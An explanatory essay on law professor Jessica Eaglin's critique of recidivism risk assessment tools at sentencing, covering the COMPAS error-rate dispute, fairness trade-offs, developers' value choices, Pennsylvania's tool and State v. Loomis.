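# Jessica Eaglin on accuracy and fairness in debates about criminal risk assessment

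## To 2016: risk scores at sentencing and the COMPAS dispute

Jessica Eaglin is a law professor at Cornell who studies the statistical tools judges use at sentencing to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. Eaglin argues that the long dispute over whether these tools are accurate, or statistically fair to Black and white defendants, neglects what punishment is for, who should decide that, and how race and mass incarceration bear on the answer. In *Technologically Distorted Conceptions of Punishment* (2019), Eaglin called for a discussion of sentencing reform that starts from human values rather than from what the technology can do. Before teaching, Eaglin worked on a national campaign against mass incarceration at the Brennan Center for Justice in New York, according to a profile by Critical Race Digital Studies.

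Mass incarceration is the growth of the US prison population since the 1970s and its concentration among Black and other marginalized people. State and federal prisons held about 196,000 people in 1970 and more than 1.6 million in 2010. Risk assessment tools spread largely in response to that growth, and the COMPAS dispute made them famous starting in 2016.

### How a score reaches a judge

A risk assessment tool scores a defendant by how often people with similar recorded traits later had a new arrest or conviction. Developers search the records of people who have already been through the criminal justice system for traits that go together with recidivism, the event they want to predict. In the tools most common at sentencing, recidivism means any new arrest within a few years. The traits include fixed ones, such as age and criminal history, and ones that can change, such as employment or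 drug dependency. Each trait gets a weight, the weights add up to a score, and cut-off points divide the scores into bands such as low, medium and high risk. The judge then applies this result, which describes a group of people with similar recorded traits, to one defendant.

Prediction at sentencing and parole is much older than these tools, but in 2001 Virginia became the first state to bring an actuarial (statistical) tool directly into judges' sentencing decisions. Other states followed, especially after the 2008 financial crisis strained their budgets, and by Eaglin's count at least thirteen required one by 2017. The score usually appears in the presentence report, which an officer of the court prepares to give the judge background on the offense and the offender. The score may influence whether the defendant goes to prison or serves the sentence in the community, the length of the sentence,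 and the conditions of supervision. In Virginia, a low score on the tool for certain drug and property offenses automatically produces a recommendation against prison.

Risk scores can also lead to a harsher sentence. *Machine Bias*, the 2016 investigation that started the dispute, was published by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica and includes the case of Paul Zilly, a Wisconsin man convicted of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. Prosecution and defense had agreed on a year in county jail. After looking at Zilly's scores, the judge rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal, the founder of the company behind the tool testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without the score.

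How much a prediction should count depends on the purpose of the sentence, and lawyers commonly recognize four purposes. Retribution means punishing people in proportion to their blame. Deterrence means discouraging the offender and others through the threat of punishment. Rehabilitation means changing the offender's circumstances or conduct so that he or she can live within the law. Incapacitation means removing the opportunity to offend, for example by imprisonment. A recidivism score bears directly on incapacitation, and on rehabilitation if it comes with an assessment of treatment needs. It has almost no bearing on retribution. Mark Boessenecker, a California judge who trains other judges in this area, told ProPublica, for example, that a man who had molested a small child daily for a year might score low because he had a job, while a homeless drunk would score high.

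### ProPublica's study of Broward County

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial tool that the company Northpointe sold to courts and corrections departments across the country. It draws on 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and staff fill in the rest from criminal records. The questions cover matters such as whether a parent ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends use illegal drugs, but they do not include race. Northpointe kept the exact calculation secret.

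ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because Broward used the scores mainly to decide on pretrial release. The county did not use them at sentencing, so the study could test the scores' predictions but not their effect on sentences. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters matched scores to court records by name and date of birth, and found wrong matches in just under 4% of a random sample. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated scores above the low band (1 to 4) as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies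 take more interest in medium and high scores.

For 7,214 people the records covered two full years. The results for Black and white defendants were these:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
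| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

The false positive rate is the share of people *without* a new arrest whom the tool had labelled higher risk. It was nearly twice as high for Black defendants (805 out of 1,795) as for white defendants (349 out of 1,488). The false negative rate is the share of people *with* a new arrest whom the tool had labelled low risk, and it was much higher for white defendants.

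ProPublica also compared defendants of the same age, sex, criminal history and later record, and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. Prior record is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the many other items in the questionnaire could help explain it, since some may predict arrest and also differ by race.

### The replies

Northpointe's researchers, William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, answered with a different measure. They calculated the share of people labeled high-risk who were later arrested again. This share is the positive predictive value, or PPV, and a tool has predictive parity if its PPV is the same for each racial group. Northpointe found that COMPAS met this condition. ProPublica's own figures come close to meeting it, with new arrests for 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who had higher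 scores.

A second reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, came in September 2016 from Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminal justice researchers, one of them at the Administrative Office of the US Courts. They relied mainly on calibration, which means that defendants with the same score have the same rate of new arrests whatever their race. They reanalyzed 5,278 of the Broward defendants. In the low band, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants had a new arrest, in the medium band 53% and 56%, and in the high band 73% and 75%. They also compared the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. They concluded that the tool had no racial bias by the testing standards that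 psychologists use, but added that they were not endorsing risk assessment at sentencing.

They objected to ProPublica's analysis because Northpointe had developed the recidivism scales for people on supervision after conviction, not for people awaiting trial. This is a fair criticism of Broward County, but it applies equally to their own finding of no bias, which comes from the same defendants. They also objected to grouping medium scores with high ones. When they counted only the high band as high risk, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew.

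COMPAS had middling accuracy, which its critics and defenders described very differently. ProPublica called it "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip", since 61% of the people with higher scores had a new arrest, while Flores and colleagues called its overall AUC of 0.71 strong. No statistic can determine how accurate a prediction must be before a court may use it to lengthen a sentence. This is one reason why Eaglin (2017), in *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, treated accuracy as a question for society, not tool developers, to settle.

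### Why both sides' figures were right

ProPublica and Northpointe had divided the same false positives by different totals. ProPublica divided them by everyone without a new arrest, and Northpointe by everyone with a high-risk label. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out how the two results are tied together. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave this identity, which holds for any group and any cut-off point:

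FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the false negative rate. PPV is the share of people labeled high-risk who have the predicted event, and p is the base rate, the share of the whole group that has it.

The identity follows from counting. Out of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly labels pN × (1 − FNR) of them high risk. For each correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates will generally differ.

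In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and the base rate of reoffending is 50% in A and 30% in B. In both groups, 60% of the people labeled high risk reoffend (the PPV), and the tool misses 40% of those who reoffend (the false negative rate).

In group A, 500 people reoffend, and the tool labels 300 of them high risk. Since 60% of the high-risk labels are correct, the tool must also label 200 people high risk who do not reoffend. The group has 500 people who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%.

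In group B, 300 people reoffend and the tool flags 180 of them. At the same PPV, it also wrongly flags 120 of the 700 people who don't reoffend, or about 17%.

In the example, a person in group A who will never reoffend is more than twice as likely to get the label, even though nobody has treated the groups differently. If people with the label were sentenced to three years in prison and people without it to one, then among people who would not have reoffended, members of group A would serve about five and a half months longer on average. Chouldechova showed that, in general, this gap in average sentence under such a policy equals the difference between the longer and shorter terms multiplied by the difference in false positive rates.

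The Broward base rates were 51% for Black and 39% for white defendants. Putting the Black base rate into the identity while keeping the white PPV and false negative rate raises the false positive rate from 23% to 38%. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for most of the gap between 23% and the 45% observed for Black defendants. The rest comes from the lower false negative rate among Black defendants, partly offset by their slightly higher PPV.

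A court could insist on equal false positive rates, but Chouldechova calculated that lowering the Black rate to the white rate, while keeping the PPV at the white level of 59%, would make the tool miss around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. The court could instead let the PPV differ, for instance by setting a separate cut-off point for each race, and Chouldechova thought this might be preferable in some cases. The same label would then correspond to a different rearrest rate in each group, which gives a judge a reason to read it differently by race.

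The difficulty extends beyond COMPAS and beyond the use of cut-off points. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a risk score can meet three conditions at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate of reoffending. The score must be calibrated within each group, its average must be the same across groups among people who reoffend, and likewise among people who do not. The theorem also applies to risk estimates that human judges make without software.

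### What the mathematics leaves open

When groups have different base rates and prediction is imperfect, somebody has to choose which kind of equality to give up, and the choice depends on which error matters more. A false positive may keep a person in prison longer because of a crime that would never have happened, and a false negative may leave a victim. Estimates that Chouldechova cites from work on risk tools put the harm of a false negative at 2.6 to more than 15 times that of a false positive. The range is wide because people differ on how much a year of someone's liberty is worth. That is a normative judgment, so more data on defendants would not narrow the range much.

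The identity also takes the base rates as given, but these measure arrests, not crimes. Police in the United States cleared 46% of violent crimes and about 19% of property crimes in 2015, so many people who reoffend are never recorded as recidivists. If the chance of getting caught differs by race, the error rates cited by both sides of the dispute may be misleading. Suppose, in the invented example, that half the people in each group reoffend, and that police catch all of them in group A but only three in five in group B. The recorded base rates would still be 50% and 30%, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate, and some of group B's "false positives" would be people who reoffended and were not caught.

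The Broward data cannot establish whether this happened there, or to what extent. Flores and colleagues wrote that racial differences in rearrest "describe the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system, not assessment bias". Their test was not meant to separate the defendants' behavior from the system's, and a judge reading a COMPAS score cannot separate them either.

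## 2017: the value choices inside a risk score

Developers of a risk assessment tool have to choose which event it predicts, and a new arrest is only one option. In *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, Eaglin traced how these tools are made, from the first data set to the label that a judge reads, and argued that developers were settling contested questions of sentencing policy along the way, mostly without guidance from lawmakers. Older sentencing laws also rest on value choices, but those are easier to see. A mandatory penalty law states which prior conviction triggers the penalty, while a defendant labeled high risk usually cannot tell what led to that label.

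### What developers decide

Developers first choose whose records to use. A University of Cincinnati team led by Edward Latessa used the records of 681 adults to build Ohio's tool for people under community supervision, as part of a study in 14 of the state's 88 counties. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission used records from four of the state's 67 counties. Patterns in those counties may not hold elsewhere.

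The records also contain errors. Eaglin imagines a report on a 27-year-old who has just completed a 100-year sentence for armed robbery. One researcher might correct the sentence to ten years, another might correct it to one year, and a third might drop the man from the study. A single correction hardly matters, but outsiders cannot know how many a developer made.

Next, developers need a yes-or-no definition of recidivism. They could count convictions, formal charges, arrests, or returns to prison for technical violations such as missing a meeting with a probation officer. Most chose arrests. The Ohio team counted an arrest for a new crime within one year, and Northpointe counted any arrest within about two years. Pennsylvania's commission followed people for three years, counting arrests and, for those sentenced to prison, reincarceration for a technical violation.

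Latessa's team had collected data on convictions and rule violations as well. They settled on arrests because convictions come later and would have required a longer study, and they wanted a finished tool within three years. Arrest records were also cheap and easy to get. The one-year window therefore came from a budget and a deadline, not from a view about how far ahead a judge should look. (Eaglin's article is inconsistent on whether the Ohio team also counted technical violations.)

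Rare events also lead developers to use broad definitions. If 45 people out of 10,000 commit murder within 18 months, a tool that never predicts murder is right 99.55% of the time but useless. Counting all violent offenses, or all arrests, gives the developer more cases to learn from. But the score may then give a likely shoplifting arrest the same weight as a likely assault, even though a sentencing judge would treat them very differently.

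Developers then choose the predictive factors. Most leave out race for constitutional and ethical reasons, though race correlates with rearrest, and many keep gender. Pennsylvania's developers chose factors that existing tools used and that their own data contained. Their draft gave separate points for past arrests and past convictions, even for the same offense, and arrest history determined almost 40% of the score. Legislatures and sentencing commissions have argued for decades over which facts about a defendant a judge may consider, yet Eaglin found no developer who referred to a state's rules on this.

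Developers also choose how to weight the factors. A method from 1928 counts every factor equally, while one from 1930 gives stronger predictors more points. Developers now agree that the two methods predict equally well, and most use equal weights because they are simpler. A defendant may still score differently under each method.

Some of these choices conflicted with state law. Minnesota and Washington barred judges from considering offenses that had not led to a conviction, and Indiana and North Carolina barred them from considering acquittals. Officials in Minnesota and Indiana nevertheless used the LSI-R, a commercial tool that counts prior arrests, in sentencing. In Minnesota, an arrest that a judge could not hold against a defendant directly could still affect the risk score the judge saw. The conflict in Indiana is narrower because its ban covers only acquittals. Washington's own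 tool counted convictions, and North Carolina decided against endorsing risk tools at sentencing.

### One set of scores, two cut-off points

Finally, someone has to decide which probability counts as high risk. In an invented example, a tool scores 1,000 defendants, giving 500 a 10% risk of reoffending, 300 a 30% risk and 200 a 60% risk. If the scores are exactly right, 50 people in the first group, 90 in the second and 120 in the third will reoffend. The table compares two cut-offs.

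| | Cut-off at 25% | Cut-off at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Labeled high risk and reoffend | 210 | 120 |
| Labeled high risk and do not reoffend | 290 | 80 |
| Reoffend without the label | 50 | 140 |

Both columns use the same underlying scores and have the same AUC, about 0.75 (counting ties as half). Most tools in use have an AUC between 0.60 and 0.80. A validity study, which checks a tool's predictions against what later happened, could confirm all of these figures without giving a reason to prefer either column.

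The columns differ only in how they treat the 300 people at 30% risk. Labeling them high risk catches 90 more reoffenders and wrongly labels 210 more people. That is worth doing only if missing a reoffender is at least 2.3 times as bad as wrongly labeling someone. Chouldechova cited estimates of this ratio from 2.6 to more than 15, which all favor the lower cut-off. The jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which favors the higher cut-off. His maxim does not fit exactly, because everyone at sentencing has been convicted, but Eaglin notes that a wrong label can still bring more punishment than a person should get.

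Virginia's legislature made part of this choice by asking for a tool that would recommend the lowest-risk 25% of certain offenders for alternatives to prison. Northpointe based its default cut-off points on ten groups of roughly equal size, and agencies could change them. With such a default, "high risk" means riskier than most of the comparison group, whatever the actual probability. Eaglin would abolish developers' defaults and require government agencies to set the cut-off points after consulting the affected communities.

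Validity studies also cannot show whether a state ought to care about arrests or convictions, or whether a factor is a legitimate reason to punish someone more. The answers depend partly on what the punishment is for. In *Predictive Analytics' Punishment Mismatch*, also from 2017, Eaglin compared sentencing with baseball, where statistical prediction worked well because everyone agreed the aim was to win. Most states let judges pursue any of the four purposes of punishment, but a tool suited to one may not suit another. A tool meant for rehabilitation, for example, should not affect how long the punishment lasts.

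Eaglin argued that the tools do not give judges the information they need even for incapacitation, the sentencing purpose that fits prediction best. A judge choosing between two and five years needs to know how each term would change the defendant's risk, but the tools did not include the length of the sentence, and few included the offense itself.

A common reply is that risk should matter only within limits set by blame. Jennifer Skeem, a psychologist at Berkeley, and Christopher Lowenkamp, one of the researchers who answered ProPublica, took this view in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (2016). In their example, blame allows a sentence of five to nine years, and a high risk score leads the judge to choose eight. This rule limits the damage from a wrong label. But it does not address Eaglin's point about incapacitation, because the score does not measure whether eight years would prevent more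 crime than five.

### Arrest data and racial disparity

Eaglin uses "equality" to mean an equal opportunity to be labeled low risk. Eaglin compares two invented defendants convicted of theft to show how a tool can deny that opportunity. One is a 25-year-old Black man from a city with a high crime rate, who left high school to care for his pregnant girlfriend. The other is a 40-year-old white woman from a quiet rural area, who has a drug addiction and no steady job. She often shoplifted as a teenager, but the stores never called the police, so a tool that counts arrests would leave out those thefts. National figures on drugs show a similar gap between conduct and records. Black Americans were 13% of the population and used drugs at similar rates to other groups, but made up 31% of those arrested for drug offenses.

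Eaglin reads the COMPAS dispute in this light, as a disagreement about fairness that began with the tool's design. But Eaglin is mistaken in writing that even if the false positive rates differed, "the true positive rates were the same". The true positive rate is the share labeled high risk among people who reoffended, and in ProPublica's data it was 72% for Black defendants and 52% for white defendants. COMPAS's defenders had shown only that Black and white defendants labeled high risk were rearrested at similar rates. Eaglin states this correctly one sentence earlier, so the error does not undo the argument, but it hides part of the disparity.

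Eaglin also goes too far in claiming that using arrest data makes it "impossible" to avoid giving Black defendants the high-risk label more often. If scores are calibrated, a group with a higher rearrest rate must have a higher average score, but the average does not determine how many people in the group cross a given cut-off point. A developer could also predict an event whose recorded rate differs less by race, or set separate cut-off points for each group, though the label would then mean different things for different groups.

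The racial gap in scores varies considerably between measures. In a study of 34,794 people under federal supervision, Skeem and Lowenkamp found that Black offenders scored an average of 0.34 standard deviations higher than white offenders on the tool that federal probation officers use to plan supervision. In earlier research they review, the gap was 0.24 on the criminal history scores in four jurisdictions' sentencing guidelines, but only 0.06 on another criminal history scale that also predicted recidivism well. Racial disparity therefore depends heavily on design, which supports Eaglin's larger thesis better than the word "impossible" does.

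Skeem and Lowenkamp disputed a related claim by other critics, that criminal history is a proxy for race. They argued that it would be a proxy only if race were the real predictor and criminal history were merely correlated with it. They found instead that criminal history explained much of the link between race and later arrest, and about two-thirds of the racial gap in scores. They also found that people with the same score had roughly the same chance of arrest regardless of race.

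In a footnote, Eaglin answers that this misses the point. A white defendant with little education or a long record would score just as badly as a similar Black defendant, but more Black defendants have those disadvantages. The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests, because Skeem and Lowenkamp accept that higher average scores could lead to unequal treatment even if the test is unbiased.

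Eaglin differs from Skeem and Lowenkamp over how far to trust arrest as a measure. Uneven policing can distort both a person's criminal history and the outcome a tool predicts, so a test that compares the two can miss the distortion. Skeem and Lowenkamp acknowledge that criminal records reflect officials' decisions as well as conduct, and that the balance differs between violent and drug crimes. Eaglin's figures on drug arrests are good evidence against counting every arrest, but they are much less relevant to a tool that predicts only serious violence.

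Anupam Chander, another law professor, had argued that software is less likely to be biased than human decisions, because much bias is unconscious and programmers must write their instructions down. Eaglin replied that the people who write the instructions still choose what to predict. Their job is to predict accurately from affordable data, and the public rarely sees their reasons for those choices.

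### Why Eaglin asks for more than disclosure

Northpointe's secrecy about COMPAS became an issue in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Other tools were hard to examine too. In 2015, the journalism professor Nicholas Diakopoulos requested documents about risk tools from agencies across the fifty states. Few responses provided much insight, and nine states refused because a private company owned the information.

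Eaglin thought disclosure was necessary but not enough. A judge or defendant can do little with raw data, and could not learn from it why the developer chose arrests over convictions. Computer scientists usually call a system accountable if people can check that it works as its makers claim. Eaglin also wanted developers and officials to answer to the public for the values in the tool, and proposed measures at three levels.

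*Transparency* means that developers disclose where their data came from and which factors they used, and that officials disclose which tool they have adopted. It does not require publishing the algorithm itself.

*Accessibility* means that people without statistical training can understand the consequences of a design. Officials might publish what would happen under different definitions of recidivism, or how the risk labels differ by race and income.

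Eaglin uses *interpretability* more broadly than the usual technical sense of a model whose workings people can follow. Her sense covers both why a tool gave a certain result and why the state is using the tool at all. If the purpose is rehabilitation, developers should offer only tools that identify needs the state can treat. If the purpose is incapacitation, as Eaglin expected in many places, officials should not present the tool as a remedy for mass incarceration.

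Eaglin suggested giving the public control over these choices through comment periods, public hearings, votes on particular features, and laws that define recidivism. These measures would slow the adoption of new tools, but Eaglin did not mind the delay because courts had long managed without such tools.

### What happened in Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania was Eaglin's main example of public influence. The legislature ordered a risk assessment tool in 2010, and the sentencing commission's researchers found that a defendant's county strongly predicted recidivism and included it in the draft. After public criticism, the commission studied the effect of removing demographic factors. Its staff recommended keeping them all, but the commission dropped county. Age and gender remained in the 2017 proposal.

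The dispute continued after Eaglin's article appeared. According to *Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms* (2019), a report by the public broadcaster WITF, four of the commission's proposals had failed by then. The fifth moved the threshold for high risk, dropped the risk labels, and provided for a fuller assessment of anyone who scored high or low. AI Now Institute's *Revisions to the Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) described the fuller assessment as part of the commission's response to its critics.

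The commission adopted a tool in September 2019 by seven votes to two. Critics still objected that it relied on discriminatory data and could increase imprisonment, according to the Associated Press' *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019). Since July 2020, the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards* have required courts to use the tool to identify cases in which a judge should get more information before sentencing. The state's 2026 code still included the Pennsylvania Statutes' *Adoption of risk assessment instrument* section, which requires the commission to have such a tool.

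The public won real changes over those nine years, but the commission still had to adopt a tool because the legislature had ordered one.

### Accuracy and majority rule

Public control may make predictions worse. Suppose, in the example of 1,000 defendants, that only county of residence separates the people at 10% risk from those at 30%. Without it, the tool gives all 800 of them a risk of 17.5%, and the AUC falls from about 0.75 to 0.68. If the cut-off is 25%, the tool no longer labels the 300 people at higher risk as high-risk, and 90 of them reoffend. If the cut-off is 15%, it now labels the 500 people at lower risk as high-risk, though 450 of them will not reoffend.

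Eaglin accepted that developers might see a loss of accuracy, but replied that a tool is more useful if it measures what the community means by risk. This is a good answer when the public changes the event to be predicted, but a weaker one when the public only removes a predictor, as in Pennsylvania. There, the better defense is that a person's address is a bad reason for more punishment, even if leaving it out makes the tool somewhat less accurate.

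A majority may also want harsher tools. Legislatures enacted mandatory minimum sentences and three-strikes laws through ordinary democratic politics. In 2017 Eaglin wrote of "society" and "the community" as though each held a single view, but the people most likely to receive a score are often a minority of voters. In *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023), which covered the Pittsburgh area, 17–21% of respondents in non-white groups strongly disagreed with the use of algorithms in criminal justice, compared with 7% of white respondents. Strong opponents were a minority in every group, but the groups where they were most common would carry the least weight in a county-wide vote.

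Ngozi Okidegbe, a law professor, has developed this criticism furthest. In *To Democratize Algorithms* (2023), Okidegbe argued that the real problem is oppressed groups' lack of power, and that hearings and public debate address only a lack of public input. Consultation may even do harm by building trust in a tool without giving those groups more power. Pennsylvania partly fits this description, because critics could change the tool but not reject it. But they opposed it for years, so consultation doesn't always make a tool look legitimate.

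Okidegbe (2022), in *The Democratizing Potential of Algorithms?*, proposed an alternative for decisions about release before trial, which was to shift power over the algorithms to the communities most affected by pretrial detention. Local commissions would control the adoption and oversight of the tools, and their members would include Black people with direct experience of incarceration or crime. Such a commission could protect a minority from a punitive majority, but it would have to justify overruling elected officials. Its members might also disagree, since people who have suffered from crime may want more detention.

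In November 2021, before that article was published, Eaglin reviewed it for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship. By then Eaglin was more doubtful about public participation than in 2017. If so many people would resist giving affected communities real power, Eaglin wrote, then government by algorithm is incompatible with racial justice. Eaglin's main question had shifted from whether the public could shape these tools to why society was unwilling to try other ways of reducing incarceration.

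## 2019 to 2021: how the focus on accuracy narrows the debate and the court cases

In 2017 Eaglin was still proposing ways to put the design of risk tools under public control. Two years later, in *Technologically Distorted Conceptions of Punishment*, Eaglin asked why nearly every argument about the tools focused on how well they predict. Eaglin blamed the "technological advancement narrative", a common story in which machines fix problems by making results uniform, and people can rely on them without harming anyone as the machines improve. People who accept this narrative ask whether a tool is accurate, or at least more accurate than an unaided judge, and treat a yes as reason enough to use it.

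### Accuracy as the answer to every objection

Eaglin finds the narrative among policymakers, scholars and judges. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model laws, endorsed risk tools at sentencing in 2017. It reasoned that courts knowingly permit preventable crimes if they have a reasonably accurate prediction and do not confine people based on it, but this reasoning leaves out the harm of false positives.

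Scholars who defend the tools often say that judges already use criminal history as a crude predictor, so a better one should be welcome. Eaglin replies with the example of Pennsylvania, whose commission was not looking for the best available prediction when it wrote its original guidelines. It based them on the seriousness of the offense and the criminal record, and left out factors related to poverty even though they might have predicted crime.

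Eaglin gives two examples of how the narrative shapes public debate. One is the exchange between ProPublica and Northpointe over COMPAS. It shows that an argument about accuracy gets attention, but not that it draws attention away from other objections, because ProPublica itself chose to measure error rates.

A speech by Eric Holder, then US Attorney General, supports Eaglin better. In August 2014 Holder told defense lawyers that judges should not base sentences on traits a person cannot control, or on crimes that have not happened. Eaglin says critics attacked Holder fiercely, mainly by citing studies showing that the tools predicted well. Such studies don't answer his objection, because even a perfect forecast concerns a crime that has not happened. But Holder had also warned that the tools could widen unjust disparities, and data were relevant to that concern. Eaglin's evidence for the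 reaction is also thin, a footnote citing Eaglin's own summary in HuffPost that August.

A small later example is *Risk Assessment Tools & Sentencing* (2020), an American Judges Association blog post that introduced trial judges to another of Eaglin's essays on risk assessment tools. It opened with the advice that judges can benefit from the tools "as long as you understand them".

### Rehabilitation, racial equality and dangerousness

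Eaglin claims more broadly that decades of prediction have changed the words people use to argue about punishment. Before the 1950s, American parole officers mainly tried to connect released prisoners with jobs, and parole boards relied on assurances that a community would take the person back. Then unskilled jobs disappeared, and prisons held a growing share of Black Americans, who faced prejudice from employers. Boards began to focus on changing the individual and used predictions to justify release.

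In the early 1970s researchers wrote guidelines for the US Board of Parole that combined the seriousness of the offense with an eleven-point risk score to give a range of months to serve. One of the researchers, Peter Hoffman, had found strong correlations between a prisoner's progress in programs, conduct in prison and risk of violating parole. He concluded that for practical purposes the risk could stand for all three. In 1974 Robert Martinson reported that, with few exceptions, prison programs had no appreciable effect on recidivism, and defenders of rehabilitation responded by looking for programs that did. Rehabilitation, which had once meant improving a prisoner's life for the prisoner's own sake, came to mean lowering a risk. Eaglin fears that judges will now regard electronic monitoring as help and impose it on people who would once have gone home with little or no supervision.

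In Eaglin's account, the idea of racial equality narrowed too. Reformers in the 1970s blamed racial disparities on the whims of individual judges, so they wrote sentencing guidelines to make punishment uniform. Researchers later reported that the guidelines had worked, but often treated criminal history as racially neutral despite uneven policing. A judge who applies such guidelines consistently still gives longer sentences to people from heavily policed neighborhoods. Eaglin calls the resulting attitude technical formalism, the belief that recidivism risk is an objective fact and that an accurate tool is legitimate no matter how its developers built it.

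By the early 1980s researchers had shown that clinicians were often wrong when they predicted who was dangerous. Researchers began to speak instead of "risk", which everyone has to some degree. Meanwhile police made more arrests for minor offenses, and people kept returning to court because of unpaid court debts. A judge may therefore see a warning of violence in a score that counts arrests of any kind.

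Eaglin attributes the change in these concepts to technology rather than to evolving human values. The evidence is strongest for rehabilitation, where Hoffman's substitution is documented. For dangerousness, Eaglin's own history gives fear of crime, electoral politics and policing at least as large a role as technology. Eaglin also concedes that many states never adopted guidelines. Comparing how judges and lawmakers talked about risk in states with and without guidelines would have been a real test of the claim, but Eaglin did not attempt it.

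### Why Eaglin came to oppose the tools

In 2019 Eaglin urged lawmakers to resist risk assessment tools, arguing that better design cannot undo the harm if the tools change what people mean by justice. Her argument depends on a distinction between two meanings of mass incarceration. Some reformers mean that the country imprisons too many people for too long, and a tool that diverts low-risk offenders might help with that. Others mean a historical system of surveillance and punishment that falls hardest on Black communities. A tool could shrink the prison population and still extend that system, by moving people from prison to intensive supervision and by making the higher scores of people in Black communities look natural. Legislators who accept supervision or prison as the response to risk may also stop considering whether to spend the money on jobs and neighborhoods.

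John Pfaff, a law professor, had recommended risk assessment tools despite "deeply problematic" correlations with race and gender, because they shield politicians and judges from blame for releasing people. Eaglin answered that bipartisan agreement on technical fixes had led the United States to mass incarceration.

Defenders also ask what judges would do without a tool. Eaglin dismisses this question too quickly by treating it as another sign of the narrative. As long as incapacitation is a lawful purpose of sentencing, a judge without a score must still guess who will offend again, and may guess less accurately. Eaglin does suggest that guidelines could instead describe in words what makes a defendant more or less to blame, or direct judges to the purpose of each sentence.

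Eaglin's stronger reply comes from the history of sentencing guidelines. The people who wrote them knew that age and employment help to predict crime, but mostly left these factors out, partly because using them would build race and class into sentences. They accepted less accurate predictions to keep the guidelines closer to their values, so states have limited prediction before and could do it again.

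### State v. Loomis

People can object in court that an accurate tool is still unjust, as Eric Loomis did in a Wisconsin case about COMPAS. According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, prosecutors said Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting, while Loomis said he drove it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. In the presentence report, he scored high on all three COMPAS scales, for pretrial, general and violent recidivism. The trial judge cited the scores among other reasons for sentencing him to six years in prison, but later said the sentence would have been the same without them.

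In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that the scores had violated his right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all his arguments.

Defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and Loomis said he could not check a score whose formula was secret. The court replied that he could see the score and check the answers that went into it, and that the trial judge had seen no more than he had. Loomis also claimed a right to an individual sentence rather than one based on what similar people had done. The justices agreed that letting the score determine a sentence would raise a serious problem, but found that the judge had also considered other facts.

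Loomis's last claim was that COMPAS took gender into account. The court answered that a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both men and women, and that greater accuracy benefits defendants as well as the system. It added that, in any case, Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender.

Eaglin wrote that the promise of accuracy persuaded the court although Loomis objected to the tool's use "even if the tool was accurate". She is right about part of the case. The passage she cites concerns gender, and on that issue Loomis did argue that a true generalization about men is an improper basis for a sentence. His claim to an individual sentence did not depend on errors either. *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, by his lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), challenged "the use and consideration" of the assessment, not only its mistakes. But the complaint about secrecy was about accuracy. The gender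 ruling is Eaglin's best evidence, because the justices answered an objection about values with a statement about classification.

The rest of the ruling fits the narrative less well. In *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, equivant, the company behind COMPAS, announced that the court "Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing". But Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote in the opinion, as quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, that the court allowed COMPAS "by circumscribing its use". Judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. They may use it to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help judge whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the conditions of that supervision.

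The distinction is hard to enforce because deciding that a man is unsafe to supervise in the community comes close to deciding that he should go to prison, and a judge can nearly always give other reasons for imprisoning him.

The court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to carry five warnings:

- The company keeps the method secret.
- The scores describe groups, so they cannot identify a particular high-risk individual.
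- Some studies suggest that the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- Its makers designed it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

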